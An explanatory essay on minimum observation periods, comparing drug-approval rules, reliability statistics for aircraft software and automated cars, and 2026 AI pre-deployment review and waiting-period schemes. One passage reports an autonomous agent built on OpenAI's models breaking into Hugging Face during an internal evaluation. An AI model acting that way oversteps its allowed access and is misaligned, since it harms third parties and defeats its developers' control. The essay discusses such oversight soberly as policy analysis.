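# Minimum observation periods before approving a new technology, from medicines to frontier AI

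## What a minimum observation period is

Regulators in the United States and Japan normally will not approve a new drug for long-term use, such as a tablet for high blood pressure, until some patients have taken it for a year. In Europe, the company may submit the one-year records after approval.

That year is a minimum observation period. A regulator that applies one will not approve a product until people have observed it, in trials or in ordinary use, for at least a set time or amount of operation. European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on the drug rule in the 1990s for medicines that patients take for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening conditions. The text is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), and the FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is the American edition.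 The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the 1995 text as the current version.

Similar-sounding rules appeared in artificial intelligence in 2026, when the White House, two members of Congress and one AI company each specified a number of days for some step between finishing a powerful model and using it. Most comparisons of these numbers with the drug rule, or with each other, are mistaken because the periods serve different purposes.

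### Observation, review and waiting

An observation period is the time during which people watch and record a product's behaviour before someone decides whether to approve it. The year on the tablet is a simple example. According to the European Medicines Agency, most side effects appear within the first few months of treatment, but some serious ones may appear only after more than six months. The delay between first use and the appearance of a harm is called the harm's latency. More staff or money cannot shorten it, so if a side effect takes nine months to develop, someone has to take the drug for nine months.

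A review period is the time a regulator or an outside evaluator has to examine a product, or the file on it, whether or not any new behaviour appears. With drugs, the review period can overlap with the observation period. A company can usually file for approval on six months of patient data, and the regulator's staff can begin reading while the patients continue towards month twelve. Doubling the number of reviewers might halve the review time, but it would not shorten the twelve months of observation.

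A 30-day government look at a finished AI model is a review period. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer shares it with other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only three. Government testers may well see the model do something new in that time, so review and observation can overlap, but the order does not tie the thirty days to how long any particular harm takes to appear.

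A waiting period is a time during which some stated use is off limits, whatever anyone does with the time. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a waiting period of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, describes the purpose as slowing recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and those help to build still better ones. For that purpose it hardly matters whether anyone studies the model during the 14 days, because the process slows just as much if the model sits idle.

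In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation and lists "testing and auditing" separately from "speed limits".

The thirty days for an AI model and the year for a tablet are not comparable measures of scrutiny, because the thirty days is the most time an examiner may take, while the year is the least time patients must be observed. None of the three AI schemes (the order, the company's rule, and a bill in Congress discussed below) sets a minimum observation period of the kind the tablet has.

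### Some terms for AI models

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A single training run can produce many checkpoints that behave somewhat differently.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. This definition is too loose for law, because the frontier moves and officials have to say which models a rule covers. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models count, using a classified test of what they can do in cyber operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Homeland Security Department power to order a shutdown, uses a financial test instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's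 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system would have to cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a test may suit a shutdown power, but it would be useless for a rule about the time before release, because a model that nobody has sold yet has earned nothing.

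An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do when it has the chance. Evaluators might give the model hacking exercises, or a long task to see whether it stays within its instructions.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for practical work inside the company that built it. Public release is when the model becomes generally available to outside customers. There may be steps in between, such as early access for a few trusted partners. Companies treat internal deployment and public release as separate decisions. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and separately paused the general release of new ones.

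The distinction matters in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, Broadband Breakfast notes. A minimum period before public release, of any length, would not have prevented it. If anything, a longer period means more months in which the model runs only inside the company.

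A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. If it kept the weights on its own servers, it could patch the model later or switch it off, but it can't do that to copies other people hold. A drug regulator that learns of a problem after approval can at least order the tablets off the shelves, but there is no equivalent order for downloaded weights. People therefore have to learn whatever they need to know about such a model before its release, while they can still act on it.

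### The five parts of a rule

A rule that sets a minimum observation period has five parts: when the period starts, what counts as exposure, what is forbidden in the meantime, what people must find by the end, and who may shorten or extend the period. Headlines tend to give only the number of days, but a long period can provide less protection than a short one if its limits on who may change the length are weaker.

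For the tablet, the observation period is counted separately for each patient. It includes only time on the dose that doctors will prescribe, so a year on half that dose does not count. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the opinion blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's fourteen days run from the end of training. The thirty days in the June order are counted back from the day the developer plans to share the model.

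It is harder to decide when an observation period begins for AI than for a drug, because the product keeps changing. A manufacturer does not normally change a tablet's chemistry during a trial, but an AI developer may test one checkpoint, continue training, and release a later one. It is then unclear whether the weeks spent on the earlier checkpoint count. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, contains a partial answer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before a model's first release and again before deployment after "substantial modifications". Somebody would still have to decide which modifications are substantial, and a developer that updates its models every few weeks would have a strong interest in that decision.

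Exposure is the amount of use that people have observed, measured in patient-years for drugs, flight hours for aircraft, miles for automated vehicles, and hours of operation for an AI model. It differs from calendar time. A hundred patients who take a drug for a year add up to 100 patient-years, and so do 1,200 patients who take it for a month, but only the first group can reveal a side effect that begins in month seven. For this reason the drug guideline sets both a number of people and a length of treatment, and a company cannot substitute one for the other. The temptation to substitute more copies for more time is much greater with software, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once and collect a thousand hours of operation in one hour.

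The kind of use matters too. The drug data must come from studies at clinical doses that the company designed in advance for the purpose. Similarly, the hours an AI model spends on test questions may be a poor substitute for hours spent on real work with real permissions.

An observation period never forbids everything, because nobody can observe a product that nobody may use. During the tablet's year, the company may not sell it, but trial patients take it every day. Anthropic's rule stops research aimed at making future models more capable, but allows alignment work (research on getting models to do what their developers intend), security work and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which category a project belongs to. The objection is fair, even if everyone involved is scrupulous, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also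 makes it more useful for building the next one. The June order is voluntary and forbids nothing, and one of its clauses rules out reading it as a licensing or preclearance requirement.

Rules also differ in what must be found by the end of the period. Some require only that the time has passed and the records are in. The drug guideline is close to this, because it has no general pass mark for side effects and regulators weigh the year's findings against the drug's benefit. Other rules set an evidence condition, under which the developer must show a stated finding before approval, however long that takes. A rule can combine a minimum period with an evidence condition. Under the Gottheimer bill, deployment would generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the NSA's recommendations, so the content of the review would matter as well as its length. The voluntary framework under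 the June order is harder to classify. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders had to guess what the government's testers were looking for.

The last part is who may shorten or extend the period, and what happens if nobody acts. A regulator can ask for a longer or larger study of a drug if animal experiments, or experience with related drugs, suggest harms that come late, and can accept fewer patients if the disease is rare. Under the Gottheimer bill, the 30 days could become 60, but the developer could deploy if the government failed to finish its review in time, MeriTalk reports. Staff shortages at the NSA would therefore allow a model to be deployed before its review was finished, whereas at a drug regulator they delay a medicine. This default arguably matters more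 than whether the period is 30 or 60 days.

Anthropic can lengthen or drop its observation period as it chooses. Amodei has said that the period may grow over time, and he recommends 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can check whether the company keeps to its dates. That probably goes a little too far, since Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An assessor with good access could look at what a model was doing in its first two weeks, but could not refuse approval as a regulator can.

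### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. A longer minimum observation period reduces the risk of the first error by giving hidden harms more time to appear before approval, but it makes people wait longer for a product that turns out to be fine. The period is needed because the regulator does not know in advance which kind of product it is reviewing.

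Harmful approvals are usually much easier to see. The people who suffer from a bad drug have names and medical records, and they can point to the product and to the official who signed. Journalists can interview them and lawyers can represent them. Someone who dies a month before a good drug reaches the market has died, as far as anyone can tell, of the disease. The family may never learn that the drug existed. To count such deaths a statistician has to estimate how many people would have lived had approval come sooner, and opponents can argue with an estimate in a way that they cannot argue with a funeral. An official who thinks about blame will therefore lean towards delay, even where the two errors cost the same number of lives. (This is an argument about incentives. It does not establish that regulators do in fact wait too long.)

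The harm from delay can sometimes be linked to a particular person. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and gives this as one reason for his sense of urgency about AI. In the same essay he calls it "reckless" to build the technology too fast. He mentions no regulator in his father's story and does not blame anyone for holding back the cure. But the example shows that the harm becomes visible only if the benefit eventually arrives and someone looks back to compare when it came with when it was needed.

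A company that applies the rule to itself may well see the harm from delay more clearly than the harm from a bad release, because delay shows up in its own accounts while much of the damage from a bad release would fall on strangers. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. A public disaster would also hurt the company through lawsuits and lost customers, but there is no good reason to expect a developer to share the drug regulator's tendency to wait.

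## How much a period of observation can reveal

A longer observation period reduces the risk of approving a harmful product by less than most people expect. The size of the reduction depends on how rare the harm is, how long it takes to appear, and how many people use the product during that period.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. Each user has a chance of 1 − p of escaping. If n people take the drug, and one person's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that they all escape is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case is therefore

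1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 people.

Researchers more often face the reverse problem of estimating how common a harm could still be after they have watched n people and seen no cases. They usually take the upper limit to be the rate p at which the chance of seeing no cases would be one in twenty. Setting that chance, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

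If researchers should have expected three cases at a given rate but saw none, the true rate is probably lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for groups of more than 30. They took it from a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

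The group sizes below all appear in the drug guideline on long-term medicines.

| People observed, with no cases | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases among a million later users at that rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm would have appeared at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 45% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 78% |

The approximation is good (the exact bound for 100 people is 2.95%). Halving the bound always takes twice as many people.

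The bound means that if the rate were 1%, a trial of 300 people would find no cases only about one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as an estimate, but finding no cases is compatible with a rate of 1% and also with a rate of zero. The bound also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule overstates risk even more when someone combines several probabilities obtained from it. Suppose a regulator lists twenty possible side effects, none of which occurred in 300 patients. Each has an upper bound of 1%, and adding the bounds suggests that up to 20% of users could suffer at least one of the side effects. But since no patient had any of them, the bound for the whole list is still 1%.

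### More users or more time

So far each user has counted once, however long they used the product. To account for time, suppose that the risk is the same every month, which is called a constant hazard. With a monthly hazard of h, the chance that n users go t months without a single case is e^(−hnt), where e is about 2.718. This chance depends on the number of users and the number of months only through their product, so observing twice as many users for half as long gives the same result.

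Observing 1,000 users for one month or 100 users for ten months gives 1,000 user-months. Either way, if no cases occur, the upper bound on the risk is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, per user per month. For someone who uses the product for a year, that is up to 3.5%. A company could therefore recruit ten times as many people and finish in a tenth of the time.

Enrolling more people can't make up for a study that ends before the harm appears. Suppose a drug damages the liver, but only after 18 months. In the first formula, p is the chance that the damage has appeared in a given person by the end of the study. In a 12-month study p is zero, so the chance of seeing at least one case, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero, however large n is. If a million people enrolled and none showed damage, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of three in a million, but that bound would apply only to the first year.

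Suppose that the damage strikes one user in ten between months 18 and 24. A study of 100 people over two years would almost certainly find it, because the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. That study has 2,400 user-months of exposure and the useless one has 12 million, so ranking them by total exposure would put the useless one first.

If the hazard of a late harm rises gradually, a short study may find a few early cases. Researchers who assume a constant hazard will then underestimate how many cases occur later.

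Observing more users can reveal rarer harms and include a wider variety of people and circumstances. It also provides a given amount of exposure sooner. Only calendar time can reveal a harm that develops slowly or builds up with repeated use. A longer period can also cover winter conditions, if the product has to work in them, and give users time to form habits they didn't have in the first week. After a harm appears, it may take months for someone to connect it with the product.

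### Proving that failures are very rare

Under the rule of three, a tiny acceptable failure rate requires a very long period of observation. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is less excessive than it sounds. Even at that rate, one critical system would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

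By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini ask instead how long the next failure-free stretch is likely to be. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then watches the system run for T hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it survives another t hours is

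T / (T + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of failing within the same length of time again, so 1,000 hours without a failure imply an even chance of one in the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would not fly enough hours either. If it has a one-in-ten chance of a failure over its whole life, at a rate of one per billion hours, it will fly about 100 million hours in total, a tenth of what is needed.

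*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure is then ten billion hours, which gives their figure of about 1.14 million years of testing before one copy would be expected to fail. Running ten thousand copies side by side would cut that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. These figures also understate the testing needed, because they are only the expected wait for a single failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as much running without any failures.

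Even if engineers fix faults as they find them and project the improvement forward, the observation period needed can be impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded bug removals. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd alone would have taken some 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the average time to failure that the testers could claim, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

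Testers can sometimes save time by skipping the periods when a system is idle. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test each time, could meet their requirement in an expected 16 days of testing. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and has no idle time to skip. They add that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers must put the system into the state it would have reached at each point and test it there, which takes even more work. This may be possible with software, but testers can't put a patient straight into the condition they would reach after 18 months.

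The numbers are smaller for cars, though still awkward. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Their formula is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. With C at 0.95 and R at 1 − 0.0000000109, the answer is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result, since 3 divided by 1.09 is 2.75. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are some 70 times as common as deaths, the same fleet would need 3.9 million miles, or two months.

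The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for testers to measure the death rate to within 20%. Testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars really were 20% safer than people, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they were safer at all. If the cars were only 5% safer, testers would need 215 billion miles. Drug researchers face the same difficulty when a side effect is already common among people who don't take the drug, because they have to distinguish the extra cases from the ordinary ones.

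On a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and it shows how much more evidence a larger fleet can gather in the same time. But a fleet of that size would almost have to consist of cars customers already use, so most of the evidence would arrive after the approval it was supposed to inform.

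The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, most of them after it opened to the public, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was struck by another vehicle. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a comparable count for Waymo has to include this one. With one death instead of none, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Clubic notes that Waymo has still driven too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

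### What the arithmetic assumes

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the conditions resemble those of later use, that the product does not change, and that somebody notices the harm when it happens. Strigini (2025), defending Kalra and Paddock in the mailing-list thread, said their argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. The formulas still produce a number when an assumption fails, so the failure can go unnoticed.

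Observations are not independent when users or failures share a cause. If 300 patients come from 30 families, and the members of each family are either all harmed or all unharmed, the trial contains only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an automated car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. A long run without failures may mean only that the car has not yet met such conditions. In some of the cases the paper analyses, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters.

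Engineers have also relied on independence between backup systems, with less success. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A modest test may not expose this problem. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the actual rate were a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours, testers could run both versions for a century and most likely see no joint failure.

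A test covers only the conditions that occur in it. If a tenth of later use takes place in snow and the test had none, a clean record is no evidence about that tenth, however many miles it covers. Waymo's comparison comes from city streets, according to Clubic, while the figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of American road. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody had a method for calculating reliability in one setting from reliability in another.

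Strictly speaking, any change to the product restarts the observation period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test results supporting a claim about the software's reliability come from the same version of that software. This applies even to repairs, because a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except by running the repaired program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They cite evidence that in some large systems that have been repaired many times, another fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

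There has since been some progress on using evidence from before a system was changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews methods for doing this, provided that the assessor has evidence to justify believing that the change was an improvement.

Missed events reduce the effective sample size. If doctors recognise only one case in five, 1,500 patients with no recorded cases provide only as much evidence as 300 patients would with full detection, and the upper bound is 1% rather than the 0.2% in the table. Even conspicuous events such as car crashes can be heavily underreported. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, compared with an estimated true figure of 382.

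Assessors may also need to know what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider software that watches an automated car and brakes when it detects danger. The software can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. The errors are hard to sort afterwards. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, and somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

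### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which produced the more discouraging of these numbers, does not account for anything engineers knew before the car went on the road. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such knowledge could bring substantial advantages if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety.

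Their approach is Bayesian. An assessor starts with a degree of belief, the prior, and revises it as results come in. A complete prior would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify, so they use a version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a certain design goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

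The number of miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is at the start. If the design goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, the hardest cars to tell apart are one that only just meets the goal and one that is only just worse than a human driver. In that worst case, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure of 275 million. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

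Prior evidence can greatly shorten a test, but in the favourable cases most of the confidence comes from that evidence rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is tested for only a thousand. Under one prior that would make this test sufficient, the observer already gives the system, before testing, a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and a thousand hours without failure raise that to 50%.

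An observer who claims to have no opinion still has to choose a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that when no event has occurred, different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice, and it recommends being candid about what one knows. Salako and Zhao show that where the independence of the trials is in doubt, an assessor whose initial confidence is too low will eventually become less confident as clean results accumulate, which makes the test futile.

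A company's record with similar products can give some confidence in a new one, but that confidence builds slowly. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance of success, or about one failure in twelve, which is far from one failure in a billion. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that interprets the pilot's controls, and they know of no way to measure that similarity.

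Design can also provide evidence of safety, though it does so better for bridges than for software. An engineer can build a bridge to hold twice its normal load and reasonably expect it to be safe in normal use. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, and often has no equivalent of load for which an engineer could add a similar margin.

One option is to require less reliability from the part that cannot be tested adequately. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would demonstrate that rate, which is feasible, and separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. Another option is to increase exposure gradually as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop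 and colleagues in which operators deploy a vehicle in stages, so that the risk is small while little is known.

Prior evidence can shorten the observation period as well as reduce the number of users needed, but to shorten the period it must show how long harms take to appear. A regulator might accept 12 months for a new drug because the harms of closely related drugs all appeared within six. That is a good reason only if researchers followed patients on the older drugs for well over a year.

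## How long a medicine must be observed before approval

Regulators had to set the one-year minimum for long-term medicines with little evidence of that kind. They acknowledged in the guideline that information on when side effects appear was incomplete for different classes of drug, and that more research would be useful.

Regulators call the guideline E1. It came from the ICH, now the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards so that companies don't have to repeat their studies for every market. The European, Japanese and American authorities endorsed E1 in October 1994, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it in March 1995. The FDA's *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) states that E1 does not bind the agency.

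### The three numbers

A company that follows E1 gives its drug to about 1,500 people in all. Some 300 to 600 of them take it for six months, and at least 100 take it for a year.

The guideline gives no calculation for the 1,500. Its European edition, EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995), says only that a company is "anticipated" to treat about that many people, including those who take the drug only briefly. The number fits the guideline's aims. It expects companies to measure well any side effect that strikes about 1% of patients within three months, but not harms rarer than one in 1,000. If 1,500 people took a drug for three months, a 1% side effect would turn up in about 15 of them, enough for a rough estimate of its frequency. A one-in-1,000 harm might turn up once or twice, or not at all. Japan accepted as few as 500 people, because companies there had to monitor a drug after approval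 anyway.

The six-month group covers the early months, when most side effects start. It is meant to be large enough to show whether the common side effects become more or less frequent as treatment goes on, and to catch delayed ones that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. If a delayed side effect affects 0.5% of patients, there is a 78% chance of seeing at least one case among 300 patients and a 95% chance among 600. The text does not include this calculation, but the rule of three would also give 600.

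The one-year group is followed to detect late side effects and those that worsen over time, both of which the guideline considers probably uncommon. It calls the number of patients to follow for a year "to a large extent a judgement", based on the chance of detecting a harm of a given frequency and on what is practical. According to the guideline, if none of 100 patients has a serious side effect in a year, there is reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3%.

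The 3% figure again comes from applying the rule of three to 100 patients. The text does not explain why a regulator should accept an upper bound of 3% rather than 1%, or why the period is 12 months rather than 18. If one of the 100 patients has a serious side effect, the upper bound rises to nearly 5%, and someone has to decide whether the drug was responsible. That is hard in a long study, which often has no placebo group followed over the same period. The evidence on late harms therefore comes from the fewest patients and is often the hardest to interpret.

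### When regulators ask for more or accept less

E1 lets regulators ask for longer or larger studies when they suspect late harms, and accept smaller ones when a disease is rare. It has three other exceptions:

- If the regulator needs to know the rate of one particular rare harm, perhaps because a similar drug caused it or a worrying case turned up in an early trial, the company needs more long-term patients.
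- If the benefit is small, reaches only a few of the people treated (as when healthy people take a drug to prevent a disease), or is uncertain because it rests on a surrogate endpoint, the company may need more patients.
- If the drug might add to an illness or a cause of death that is already common among its users, the trials may have to be large enough to detect an increase of a size fixed in advance.

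The drafters attached no numbers to any of these. Detecting whether a drug makes a common illness more frequent can take an enormous number of patients. In 2007, a pooled analysis of trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. In the comparison groups, about 36 patients in 10,000 had one. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013), by Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, estimates that a single trial would need about 60,000 patients to detect that difference reliably, and says a trial of that size would be difficult to run before approval. European regulators eventually suspended the drug, and the FDA restricted it.

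### How many patients companies actually study

To check what companies had done, Duijnhoven and colleagues counted the people who had received each medicine before approval. They included all 200 medicines with a new active substance that the European Union approved through its central procedure from 2000 to 2010. Thirty-nine of these were orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

| Type of medicine | Number of medicines | Median number of people studied |
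|---|---|---|
| Standard, chronic use | 84 | 2,338 |
| Standard, intermediate use | 27 | 878 |
| Standard, short-term use | 50 | 1,315 |
| All standard medicines | 161 | 1,708 |
| Orphan medicines | 39 | 438 |

Companies had tested 21 of the 39 orphan medicines on fewer than 500 people. An earlier study of British applications from 1987 to 1989, before E1 existed, had found that successful drugs were tested on a median of 1,480 people. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but E1 seems mostly to have formalized what companies were already doing.

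Of the 84 medicines for chronic use, 69 (82.1%) met the six-month criterion and 67 (79.8%) met the twelve-month one. These figures probably understate compliance, because the totals show that a medicine also needed at least 1,000 people overall to pass either test, and that it failed if the public assessment report gave no figure. (A note under the paper's table implies that missing figures didn't count as failures, but the percentages are only correct if they did.) Of the 17 medicines that failed the twelve-month test, ten had no published figure, three had enough one-year patients but fewer than 1,000 people in total, and only four are known to have had fewer than 100 patients on the drug for a year. The study also counted HIV drugs as medicines for chronic use, although E1 covers only conditions that are not life-threatening.

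Duijnhoven and colleagues considered the standard a bigger problem than the failures to meet it. They argued that 100 patients for a year is too few, and proposed 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients. If none of 1,000 patients had a serious side effect, the upper bound on the one-year rate would be 0.3%, compared with 3% for 100 patients. They conceded that a larger requirement could delay new drugs. The delay might be modest, though, because 1,000 patients can take a drug over the same twelve months as 100, and most of the extra time would be spent recruiting them. Companies had already given 25 of the 84 medicines to more than 1,000 people for a year. Following more patients for a year would still not reveal a harm that begins in month 18.

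### Animal studies

Companies also give the drug to animals for fixed periods, partly to decide how long people can safely take it in a trial. According to EUPATI (2015), a European programme that teaches patients about drug development, the animal studies for most trials of up to six months should last as long as the trial. For longer trials, the company needs six months of data from a rodent and nine from a non-rodent, such as a dog. These chronic toxicity studies can run during human trials, so they need not add their full length to the time before approval.

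The FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) describes how regulators settled on nine months as a compromise. By 1991 they agreed on six months for rodents, but for other animals some wanted six months and others twelve, so companies were running partly duplicate studies. The three authorities examined 16 cases in which they could compare six months of data with twelve. In some, the longer study had revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree whether the studies were similar enough to compare. In several, the animals showed effects by month twelve that nobody had seen by month six. The regulators never agreed on whether those late effects mattered for patients, but they concluded that a nine-month study would, or could, have detected them.

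This is better evidence than there was for E1's one-year period, because it comes from comparing a shorter period with a longer one. It still covers only 16 cases, and "could have" does not rule out harms that a nine-month study would miss.

The FDA also listed drugs for which it might prefer a different length of animal study. Six months may be enough for drugs that people take briefly and occasionally, such as migraine treatments, and for cancer chemotherapy, where doctors already have plenty of long-term human data. Twelve months may be better when there is little human experience with the drug, as with the first drug of a new type or one that people will take for years after a short trial based on a surrogate endpoint.

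Cancer takes longer still to appear. For decades, companies have tested most drugs intended for long-term use for cancer risk by dosing rats for two years, which is most of a rat's life. This is meant to fit a lifetime of exposure into a period short enough for drug development. It is the closest drug testing comes to avoiding the long wait for cancers to appear, but it works only if a drug that causes cancer in people after decades also causes it in rats within two years. Companies usually tested a second species too, normally the mouse (*EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity*, 2023).

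In August 2022 the ICH finished an addendum that sometimes lets companies omit the two-year rat study. Eglovitch (2022), in *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*, describes the alternative as a "weight of evidence" approach. A company uses set criteria to judge whether two years of rat data would add anything useful to what it already knows about how the drug works and the drug's effects in other studies. Most of that knowledge is usually available by the end of phase 2, the mid-sized human trials before the large final ones. The FDA's *S1B(R1) addendum to S1B testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) is the American edition, and it lists fewer animal experiments and more attention to mechanisms as advantages of the change.

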